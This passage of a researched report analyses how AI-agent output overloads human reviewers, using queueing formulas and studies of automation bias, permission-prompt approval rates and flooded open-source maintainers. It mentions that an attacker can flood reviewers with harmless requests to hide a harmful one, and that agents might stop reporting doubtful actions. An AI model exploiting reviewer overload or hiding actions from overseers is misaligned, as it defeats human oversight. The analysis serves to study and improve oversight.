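| Share of reviewed cases that return | Reviews needed per hour | Mean time to a final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 20 minutes |
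| 10% | 10 | 33 minutes |
| 20% | 11.25 | 100 minutes |
| 25% | 12 | No stable average |

These times exclude the time a case spends with the agents between reviews. The approver can keep up only if the share of cases returned stays below the share of time that was free before any returns, which is 25 per cent here. Thorough review can use up much of that margin. In the earlier example where agents repaired a fifth of inherited errors, 13.7 per cent of letters reached the approver with a mistake. An approver who caught and returned every one would have 10.4 reviews to do an hour, and the mean time to a final decision would rise from 20 to 44 minutes.

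Working faster doesn't necessarily help, because the approver permanently settles *μ*(1 − *p*) cases an hour. At five minutes a case with 10 per cent returning, that is 10.8. If the approver cuts the review to four minutes and the share returning rises to 30 per cent, it falls to 10.5.

*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) analyses language-model services where a failed answer goes back into the queue immediately, so lowering quality to clear a backlog soon adds to it. This effect is easy to miss when mistakes take longer to return. An insurance customer may take weeks to complain, so an approver who rushes would first see the queue shrink and might conclude that the shorter review was working.

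### How AI help can lengthen the wait

The variation in review times matters as well as their average. If the reviewer's utilisation is *U* and the mean review time is *S*, the mean wait before a review starts is

*U*/(1 − *U*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *S*

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which still assumes random arrivals but allows any distribution of review times. *c*² measures how much those times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the M/M/1 model *c*² is 1, so the insurer's cases wait 15 minutes and then take five minutes to review. If every review took exactly five minutes, *c*² would be zero and the wait would be 7.5 minutes.

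Now suppose that 95 per cent of reviews take two minutes and the other 5 per cent take an hour. The mean review time falls slightly, to 4.9 minutes, but the mean wait rises to 52 minutes because about nine more cases arrive while the approver spends an hour on a difficult one. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, very long cases account for much of its variation.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, argue that AI help can produce this pattern. The AI supplies a draft quickly and most drafts need only a short review, but an error that escapes the review can take hours to repair. In their main example, people need an average of one hour to do a task by hand, with little variation. With AI, they spend half an hour reviewing each draft, and 15 per cent of tasks need repairs later. The average falls to 0.85 hours, repairs included, while *c*² rises from 0.10 to 1.25.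 Their formula gives these waits:

| Tasks arriving per hour | Mean wait, work done by hand | Mean wait, with AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | About 1 hour 45 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 0.9 | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

AI lengthens the wait when the team has time to spare and shortens it when the team is close to overload. Near overload, the team has little spare capacity, so a small reduction in average work increases that capacity by a large proportion.

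However, each task also takes nine minutes less to handle, so the total time for waiting and handling in this example is never much more than a minute longer with AI. Bartolucci and Vivo's formula also probably overstates the wait, because it treats a review and any later repair as one continuous block of work. In practice, the repair would usually come back as a separate task, and other work could be done in between. The mechanism is sound, but it does serious harm only when AI saves little time or the rare repairs are very long.

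### When agents relieve an overloaded team

If people can't keep up with the work by hand, the first concern is whether AI reduces the total amount of human work. Bartolucci and Vivo's condition is

*r* + *pR* < *H*

where *r* is the review time, *p* is the chance that an error escapes, *R* is the average time to repair it and *H* is the time to do the task by hand. The time the AI takes to write a draft doesn't appear, because it uses none of the reviewer's time.

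Meeting this condition isn't enough if the remaining work still exceeds the team's capacity. Suppose nine claims arrive each hour and one employee needs eight minutes to process each by hand, which adds up to 72 minutes of work an hour. With the agents, the employee spends five minutes reviewing each claim and 40 minutes repairing each escaped error. If 2.5 per cent of claims contain an escaped error, the average is six minutes a claim, or 54 minutes of work an hour, and the queue is stable once more than two thirds of claims go through the pipeline. If 5 per cent do, the average is seven minutes, which is still less than eight, but nine claims need 63 minutes of work an hour, so the employee falls behind even if every claim goes through the pipeline.

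The apparent savings depend on who repairs the errors. If a complaints department does, the approver still records five minutes a case whatever the error rate, and the pipeline appears to save more work than it does. A company may also use the time saved to improve service instead of cutting staff. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) finds that adding a chatbot does not necessarily reduce the number of people a company needs, because the best policy may be to have them resolve cases more thoroughly.

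Bartolucci and Vivo also calculate how carefully a reviewer should check each draft when time spent on one case delays the others. Their reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and examines it only if that probability exceeds

*θ*/(*κK*)

Here *θ* is the loss from the delay that an extra unit of review time causes, *κ* is how effectively review finds errors, and *K* is the loss if an error gets through. A busier queue raises *θ*, so the reviewer lets more drafts through unexamined and spends less time on the rest. In one example, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from 10.6 to 32.9 per cent. The reviewer would then pass a draft with a 30 per cent chance of error unexamined, even though the team's utilisation is only 62 per cent.

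This calculation shows that a reviewer can rationally check less under load without being tired or careless, though real reviewers may not follow the rule. The example also relies on invented values that make an escaped error only four times as bad as delaying one task by an hour. A wrongly refused insurance claim could be far worse, which would lower the threshold.

### Escalation rules and staffing

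An organisation that sends only exceptions to people can influence both how many cases enter the queue and how quickly people handle them. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) makes this point about a chatbot backed by human staff, where spending more on the chatbot reduces the first and scheduling determines the second.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for enforcing rules on agents while they run, applies the same idea to escalations. With *c* reviewers sharing one queue, the mean wait before a review starts is

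*P*/(*cμ* − *λ*)

where *P* is the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy. A standard result called the Erlang-C formula gives *P* from the number of reviewers and their utilisation. For the insurer:

| Approvers | Cases per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 9 | 37.5% | 49 seconds |
| 2 | 18 | 75% | 6.4 minutes |
| 1 | 11 | 92% | 55 minutes |
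| 2 | 22 | 92% | 26 minutes |

Cases wait less when two approvers share a queue than when one works alone at the same utilisation, because a long case occupies only one of the two. Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) credits Halfin and Whitt with the square-root staffing rule, under which the number of extra staff grows with the square root of the workload. If a workload that would fully occupy four reviewers requires two extra people, one that would occupy 100 requires about ten.

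Besanson's main point is that whoever writes the escalation rule also sets *λ*. In an example from purchasing, an agent must get a manager's approval for any order of €50,000 or more. Lowering the limit would protect more orders but send more of them to the same managers, and the wait would rise steeply as those managers approached full utilisation. An organisation therefore has to decide how many people will handle the escalations when it chooses a safe limit.

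Besanson compares the expected wait with the reversibility window, the time in which someone can still undo the action without extra cost. In the purchasing example, the system follows a default-deny rule and refuses the order if nobody has reviewed it within ten minutes.

Comparing the average wait with the window is too lenient a test, though. With 8 cases an hour, the insurer's single approver has a mean wait of exactly ten minutes, but about 34 per cent of cases wait longer than that. The actual share would be somewhat lower, because refusing those cases would shorten the queue for the others, but many legitimate actions would still fail. An organisation should base staffing on the share of cases that miss the window.

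The escalation rule could also change with the backlog. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) derives a policy that sends a question to an expert only if the expected loss from accepting the model's answer exceeds the cost of the expert's time plus the expected loss from delaying future questions. The best threshold therefore depends on how many cases are waiting. When the queue is full, the policy accepts the model's answer, which is the opposite of default-deny. That may suit customer enquiries where mistakes do little harm, but it would be a poor rule for large payments.

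Besanson also argues that halving escalations, by having agents plan around the rules, helps an overloaded team more than adding staff. The formula supports this only for larger teams. For one approver with 11 cases an hour, halving arrivals cuts the wait from 55 minutes to about four, while adding a second approver cuts it to just over one minute. In a team of ten, one more person adds only a tenth to capacity, so halving arrivals helps more. The reduction is useful only if the agents attempt fewer doubtful actions, not if they stop reporting them.

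### Growth that outpaces hiring

Hiring can solve a fixed shortage of reviewers but may not keep up with a growing workload. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, studies institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions cheaper to produce. Careful review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of submissions in a period, *L* is the time needed to review one properly and *C* is the available review time. Naito lets the load *V* × *L* grow by a fixed percentage *g* each year, while hiring adds a fixed amount of capacity, a share *a* of the starting level. If capacity starts at *s* times the load, the load reaches capacity after *t* years, when

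(1 + *g*)ᵗ = *s*(1 + *at*)

This happens eventually for any positive *g*. The insurer's approver has 45 minutes of work to do each hour, so *s* is 60/45, or about 1.33. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year and the insurer hires nobody, the load reaches capacity after about 13 months. Adding 15 per cent of the original capacity every year extends this to about 26 months.

A one-time increase in capacity also delays overload by less than its size suggests. At 30 per cent growth and with no further hiring, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95 per cent cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Reducing the growth rate has a more lasting effect. At 15 per cent growth instead of 30, the insurer would have about 25 months before overload instead of 13.

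Delays become serious before the load reaches capacity. In the example without hiring, arrivals grow from 9 to 11 cases an hour in about nine months. This triples the mean time to a decision, even though the approver still has 8 per cent of the working day free.

Naito does not measure these growth rates, and the result depends on compound growth continuing. He also limits the argument to settings where anyone can submit. The number of claims an insurer receives depends largely on how many policies it has sold, so it may not grow by 30 per cent a year. The argument is more relevant if the insurer keeps adding agents that create several approval requests per claim, but then the insurer controls the growth.

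Limiting reviewers' hours protects the reviewers but not necessarily the people who are waiting. Naito shows that such a cap limits the time spent on review but not the backlog. If 13 cases an hour reach an approver who can properly examine 12, the backlog grows by 40 cases in a 40-hour week. After ten weeks, 400 cases are waiting, and a new one takes more than 33 working hours to reach the front. With the cap, overload at least causes a visible delay instead of a hidden decline in quality. Preventing the delay would require limiting what enters the queue.

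### Arrivals that are not independent

Agents often send cases in clusters, which breaks the assumption of independent arrivals. Suppose the pipeline works overnight and releases 72 cases at nine in the morning instead of sending 9 an hour throughout the day. The approver's utilisation over the eight-hour day is still 75 per cent, but the average case now takes about three hours to get a decision instead of 20 minutes. An approver who takes no breaks decides the last case at three in the afternoon.

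For less regular clusters, Bartolucci and Vivo use Kingman's approximation. It replaces (1 + *c*²)/2 in the waiting-time formula with

(*a*² + *c*²)/2

where *a*² measures variation in the gaps between arrivals in the same way that *c*² measures variation in review times. Independent random arrivals have an *a*² of 1. If bursts raise it to 9, the insurer's mean wait increases from 15 minutes to about 75. A similar correction exists for several reviewers, and *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) uses it to check a simulated code-review queue with two people.

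These corrections don't cover every kind of burst. Kingman's approximation assumes that the gaps between arrivals are independent, but a retry storm produces many short gaps in a row. The arrival rate can also depend on earlier work. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) models software agents that escalate more often as technical debt, the extra work created by poor or hurried code, builds up. For a rare fault, dividing the extra cases by spare capacity is more useful than any long-run average, because the queue may not settle before the next fault.

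### What a short queue can hide

The formulas also treat *μ* as fixed, although people change their pace. Kagan (2026), in *What's in a Queue?*, tested this with online workers who filled virtual grocery orders. In the first experiment, 100 workers completed orders about 20 per cent faster for a short time after a new one arrived, with no detectable change in their error rate. Another group, who could not see the queue or new arrivals, had about the same overall speed and accuracy, which suggests that workers who could see the queue slowed down again in quieter periods.

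Working faster for a while would only slightly reduce the approver's week-long backlog. The grocery task is also a poor guide to errors in review, because workers had a clear list to match and had to redo an order with too many mistakes. An approver who overlooks a wrong date can finish the case without any sign of the error.

People can also save time by relying more on the machine. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026), participants with a high workload were more willing to follow an algorithm's advice. Participants with an algorithm worked faster than those without one only when the workload was high and the algorithm was good. They became especially fast in later periods, as they increasingly accepted its advice by default. The good algorithm improved their recommendations, so relying on it was often sensible, but a reviewer who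 accepts advice by default provides little protection when the advice is wrong.

However, average review time can drop even when reviewers aren't hurrying. *On First Come, First Served Queues with Two Classes of Impatient Customers* (2017) shows that the average can change with load just because the mix of cases changes. If the policy database fails and sends the insurer's approver dozens of identical escalations, the approver may dismiss each in seconds while still giving normal claims five minutes.

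Reviews can also take longer under load. According to Kagan's summary of earlier research, workers usually speed up when busy but may tire and slow down at very high loads. *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (2015) analyses a different cause, in which a delayed case needs more work and holds up every case behind it. For example, a customer who has waited a week may send new documents that the approver has to read. If reviews take six minutes instead of five, the insurer's spare capacity falls from three cases an hour to one, and the burst of 120 cases takes 120 hours to clear instead of 40. If reviews take longer than six minutes and 40 seconds, the backlog grows even at the normal nine cases an hour.

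If an approver spends only two minutes on each case, the mean time to a decision falls from 20 minutes to under three, and the burst clears in less than six hours. These figures don't show whether the approver still opens the claim form. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the age of the queue together with the time spent on each case, the share of decisions that reviewers override, and the share of planted errors they catch. The insurer could plant a refusal letter like the one in the burst-pipe claim.

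## What overload does to a reviewer's judgement

When cases arrive faster than the approver can examine them, the easiest step to skip is opening the claim form, which in the burst-pipe case holds the only evidence of the mistake. Reid and colleagues call it oversight saturation when agents produce more than their overseers can examine carefully. They warn that it can set in unnoticed long before a failure gets through. An approver who has stopped checking still decides most cases correctly, because most letters are sound.

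A reviewer's judgement may suffer because of hurry, but also because the reviewer trusts the agents too much, tires of repeated approvals, stops expecting rare errors or loses the skill to recognise them. Some of these effects are well established and others are disputed. Most of the evidence comes from people who weren't overloaded.

### Less time for each case

If duplicates double the arrivals to 18 an hour and the approver tries to keep up, each case gets 3 minutes 20 seconds instead of five minutes. The damage depends on which checks the approver drops. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how the number of checks affects the defects caught, using AI reviewers because they are easier to control than people. Claude agents examined drafts with planted defects and could look up a fixed number of items. They caught none of the defects without look-ups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent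 with three and all of them with nine. A single look-up found the defect twice as often as a random choice would have, so the agents could tell to some extent which line was wrong.

A rushed approver could use the same approach to catch an incorrectly added total, but it would not help with the date 5 March, because nothing about that date looks suspicious.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that people spent longer on tasks where they caught a defect in an agent's code than on tasks where they missed it. Their 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, spending an average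 of 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they missed it.

Part of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the defect after finding it. Participants who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time without typing (62 per cent, compared with 43), which would fit careful reading. But nobody hurried the participants, so the experiment doesn't show that a shorter review causes more misses. The better reason to expect this is that comparing a letter with a form takes time, and an approver who skips the comparison can't find the difference.

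### Trusting the agent too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research from several fields on this bias and a related effect called anchoring. People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. The insurer's approver starts by reading a finished letter, which makes them more likely to agree with it.

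Both effects are well established, and they don't require a heavy workload. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings. Snyder and colleagues' experiment with busy participants suggested that workload may make the bias worse.

Reviewers often can't tell when they have missed something. In the programming study, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived. Their ratings were almost as high when they missed a defect as when they caught one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for caught defects and 3.5 for missed ones. Managers who want to know whether approvers are checking should therefore ask what they did with a case instead of how sure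 they are.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. In one pair of tasks per participant, the agent's code failed the automatic checks. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a sound task came in between. These numbers are small, and over the whole experiment participants were no better at finding silent defects after a visible failure than before one. Detection improved from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second, after participants saw how their earlier solutions had performed, although practice may explain some of the gain. The insurer's approver gets such feedback only if a customer complains.

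### Checking an agent that uses a web browser

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that operates a web browser much as a person would. The agent displays a written log of its steps along with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

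In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The results that person and agent produced together were wrong for 1 of 9 completed pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive, and some saw a problem but trusted the result anyway.

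The second study asked participants whether an agent's finished answer was correct, and compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. In their explanations, people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result, since the agent can follow every step and still misread a price.

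For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that linked the checklist to the log, the screenshots and the original websites. Each participant judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
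| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7, when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts, which follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, show that the new interface did not help anyone find more errors. The two additional correct judgements came from participants accepting sound answers that they had rejected with the old display. The new interface saved some time and made people more confident, most of all when they were wrong.

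With 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement, or even a moderate decline. The participants' misplaced confidence may have come from the interface, which based its description of the agent's work on the agent's log. If the log wrongly listed a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick beside it. The insurer would have the same problem with a screen that showed "date of loss: checked" based on the intake agent's record.

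### How developers save effort

Developers have found their own ways to cope with more output than they can read. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about their use of coding agents. The developers set limits before the work began, planned it with the agent, and reviewed the result. They sometimes watched the agent work, but rarely closely, partly because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. Most of their effort went into planning and the final review.

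For the final review, Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts:

- judging the agent's plan and assuming that it had followed the plan
- treating code as correct if it passed its tests
- skimming the code, the summary or the agent's explanation for anything odd
- trusting the agent when the subject was unfamiliar.

These shortcuts save time, but other evidence shows that each can let errors through. The silent defects in the programming experiment passed the automatic checks. In the second browser study, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, though different models often make the same mistake.

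The developers also said that when they asked an agent to fix one fault, it might change other parts of the code, so they felt they had to read everything again. A correction could therefore take nearly as much attention as the first review.

One developer took no shortcuts and read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which seems fair for a prototype. But the interviews did not measure how many errors got through, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews also took place in July and August 2025, and newer agents that work for hours would probably give developers more to read.

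### What approval rates can and cannot show

For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent and suggests that many users approve by reflex.

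The figure alone can't prove that, because an approval rate mainly reflects how many requests are harmless. Anthropic's automatic check, for example, let through 99.6 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of requests, and one who catches only one of the ten dangerous requests approves 99.9 per cent.

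The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented, so they were willing to refuse some things. That comparison has limits too, because a user may reject a plan over taste, while a request to run a single command offers less to disagree with.

Some prompts also give the reviewer too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and files. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Reading that prompt for longer would not have revealed the danger. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) mentioned giving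 up on review because of time pressure, fatigue and information overload, reasons that again have little to do with trusting the agent.

Planting a dangerous request among the real ones measures reviewers' judgement much better than their approval rate does. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

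Anthropic used this result to support replacing most human approvals with its own software, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work. But the detection rate was only 13.6 per cent, so reviewers could improve a lot and still approve most dangerous commands.

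### Does repeated approval cause fatigue?

Fatigue could explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but there are other possible explanations. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has good reason to expect another. Testers who approve without reading also get through prompts faster, so they may make up more of the group that reached 50. Randomising the position of the dangerous prompt would help to separate these effects, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so. The cause matters in practice because a break can relieve a reviewer's tiredness without changing what they expect to see.

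Decision fatigue is the stronger claim that the act of making decisions makes later ones worse. Its best-known evidence is a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent to nearly zero over a session, then recovered after a food break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the cases were not heard in random order. Prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to win parole, tended to appear just before the breaks.

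The psychological theory behind the claim, ego depletion, holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, but large replications have found little support for it. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) coordinated tests in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, close to zero. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) used 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants and found an effect of 0.06.

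Those experiments used short tasks, so they can't rule out tiredness after a day of reviewing claims. They do make it unwise to assume that each approval uses up a fixed amount of willpower, or to set a quota of decisions on that basis. The vigilance decrement has firmer support. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people who monitor for a rare signal detect it less often over time.

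### Errors that hardly ever occur

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, participants searched images for a target object. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff later found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, so some of the misses were hasty responses. A short delay between approving a letter and sending it might help an approver in the same way, by giving them time to withdraw it.

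Naito argues that as agents become more accurate, their errors become rarer and therefore harder for people to catch, and cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that keeping supervisors vigilant then requires higher pay. Tony Garcia, a security chief interviewed in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, worries that if perhaps 99 per cent of an agent's code is fine (his impression, not a measured rate), his team will get used to approving it and miss the exception.

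More accurate agents still help overall. Suppose the share of faulty letters falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and the approver's miss rate rises from 16 to 30 per cent, as in the image experiment. Faulty letters that reach customers then fall from 1.6 to 0.3 per cent of all letters. That is about a fifth of the earlier rate, whereas it would have been a tenth if the approver's miss rate had not risen.

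Growth in volume can cancel a gain in accuracy. Naito gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half, even though each decision is more likely to be right.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer needs to know the work well enough to see what is wrong with it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners in the programming language resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice in delegating work does not seem to replace knowledge of the work.

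Automation can erode that knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues trace the concern to Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators of automated systems lose practice at the tasks they must take over when the system fails. They go further and argue that overseeing AI agents degrades the overseer. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from people who use AI to do a task rather than oversee the AI's work.

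One of the more direct measurements of skill loss comes from a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in workload or patients may account for part of the fall. It is therefore plausible that reviewing agents also erodes skill, but how quickly and by how much is unknown.

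Overload could speed up the loss of an approver's skill at assessing claims. An approver with spare time can practise by occasionally assessing a claim from the original form before reading the agents' answer. This practice is likely to be among the first things approvers drop when the queue grows.

### Has anyone tested the load itself?

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied how much agent output people must review and measured how many errors they catch. Existing studies mostly vary the display or the type of error. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), for instance, gave 80 volunteers 12 approval decisions each and changed only the interface. The browser study had people supervise three tasks at once, but it had no comparison group that supervised just one.

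*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a result that complicates the case for fewer prompts. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. Another set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. A third relied on an automated reviewer.

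The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who were asked to approve each action. The rules were seldom the cause, because participants had set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in the group with rules.

Fewer prompts did not make these people more careful. But the groups also differed in other ways, and 18 decisions is a light load, so the result is weak evidence about someone who faces hundreds. It does suggest that showing fewer prompts is not enough if people still don't recognise the dangerous ones.

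### Alarm floods in control rooms

Operators of industrial plants faced this problem decades before AI agents. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reported in 1997 that a valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and that liquid had built up where the operators did not expect it.

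In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. No one could have investigated each alarm at that rate. The regulator found that the plant had too many alarms and prioritised them poorly, and that the displays did not give operators an overview of what was happening. Overload was one of several causes. The investigation also criticised maintenance, plant modifications and the decision to keep the unit running.

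A single disturbance set off many alarms at Milford Haven, just as one database failure would send the insurer's approver 27 escalations an hour. The messages can hide the fault that connects them. An attacker can create the same conditions by flooding reviewers with harmless requests that conceal a harmful one.

In 1999, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, an industry body, published guidance on alarm systems known as EEMUA 191. It recommends a long-term average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The Milford Haven operators received alarms at about 25 times the maximum rate recommended after an upset.

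These limits don't transfer directly to reviewing agents. Under the first limit, the insurer's approver would be overloaded at more than six cases an hour, even though nine leave a quarter of the hour free. A control-room operator has to run a plant between alarms, while the approver only reviews cases. But the guidance treats the number of messages a person receives as part of the plant's design, so it expects engineers to fix an alarm flood and doesn't expect operators to cope by concentrating harder.

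## Measured overloads of human reviewers

No experiment has isolated the effect of review load, so the best evidence comes from workplaces where the load has already grown. Open-source maintainers, a software company and two AI laboratories have released figures on how much AI-made work reaches people or how much of it people review. None of them tracked errors from one agent to the next, so the figures don't show how errors cascade.

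### Mostly correct reports on the Linux kernel list

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. People who found a security flaw in it could long report it to a private mailing list, where maintainers (the developers responsible for the code) check the report and arrange a fix. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, the maintainer Willy Tarreau said in March 2026 that the list had gone from two or three reports a week two years earlier to five to ten a day, which is 12 to 35 times as many.

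Most of the new reports describe real flaws, but their accuracy did not reduce the maintainers' workload and may have increased it. A real flaw usually takes more work than a false alarm. If a maintainer hypothetically needed half an hour to dismiss a false report and two hours to confirm a real flaw and arrange a repair, fifty false reports would take 25 hours and fifty real ones would take 100. Work on real flaws makes the kernel safer, but the project still has to find people to do it.

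In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the project's private list for reporting flaws "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. People who report flaws there can't see one another's messages, so maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates and directing people to fixes merged weeks before.

Language models often choose the same wrong answer, as the experiments on correlated errors showed. On the kernel list, the overlap is in correct findings, and it still costs the maintainers time. If five people report each flaw, the list receives five messages per flaw however accurate the tools become. As with the insurer's reworded letters, software can't easily discard the copies, because each reporter may describe the flaw differently. (The project now asks people to report AI-found flaws in public, where others can see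 them.)

Tarreau's figure is a maintainer's rough estimate of how many reports arrive. It doesn't separate duplicates from distinct flaws or include the hours each report takes, so it isn't enough to calculate the maintainers' utilisation. Torvalds' complaint is more direct evidence of overload, but neither statement shows whether a hurried maintainer missed a serious flaw. The reports came from people who ran AI tools and sent in the results, and there is no sign that a chain of agents passed errors along.

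### curl after the end of its bug bounty

In January 2026 curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws, and stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg hoped that removing the reward would discourage "AI slop", reports that people generate with AI and send in without checking. The project tried taking reports through GitHub and email, found this less effective than it had expected, and returned to HackerOne a month later without bringing back the payments.

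In April, Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Reports had become better and more numerous, and the rate of confirmed vulnerabilities was higher than in 2024, before AI-written reports became common. He expected this "avalanche" to worsen the overload of maintainers, especially in projects that can't add people.

The kernel list was also receiving mostly sound reports by March, which curl's decision to end its bounty can't explain. Better AI tools probably account for part of the improvement at curl too. Comparing reports from before and after January doesn't separate the effects of better tools and the end of the bounty, and the change in reporting channels complicates the comparison further.

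Some teams still receive mostly poor reports. In May 2026 Jarom Brown, a security engineer at GitHub, complained of a large number of submissions that showed no real security impact. A quick way to reject such reports would help his team far more than it would help curl and the kernel, which need more people to repair flaws.

Delay can also drive away good reporters. Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, said that organisations were taking far longer to review legitimate reports and that he couldn't see himself continuing to send original research to some programmes. If many researchers like him stopped, the average report would get worse as the queue grew, and reviewers would have to reject more junk for each real flaw. This is one researcher's account, so it shows only how such a spiral could begin.

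### A software company with twice the pull requests

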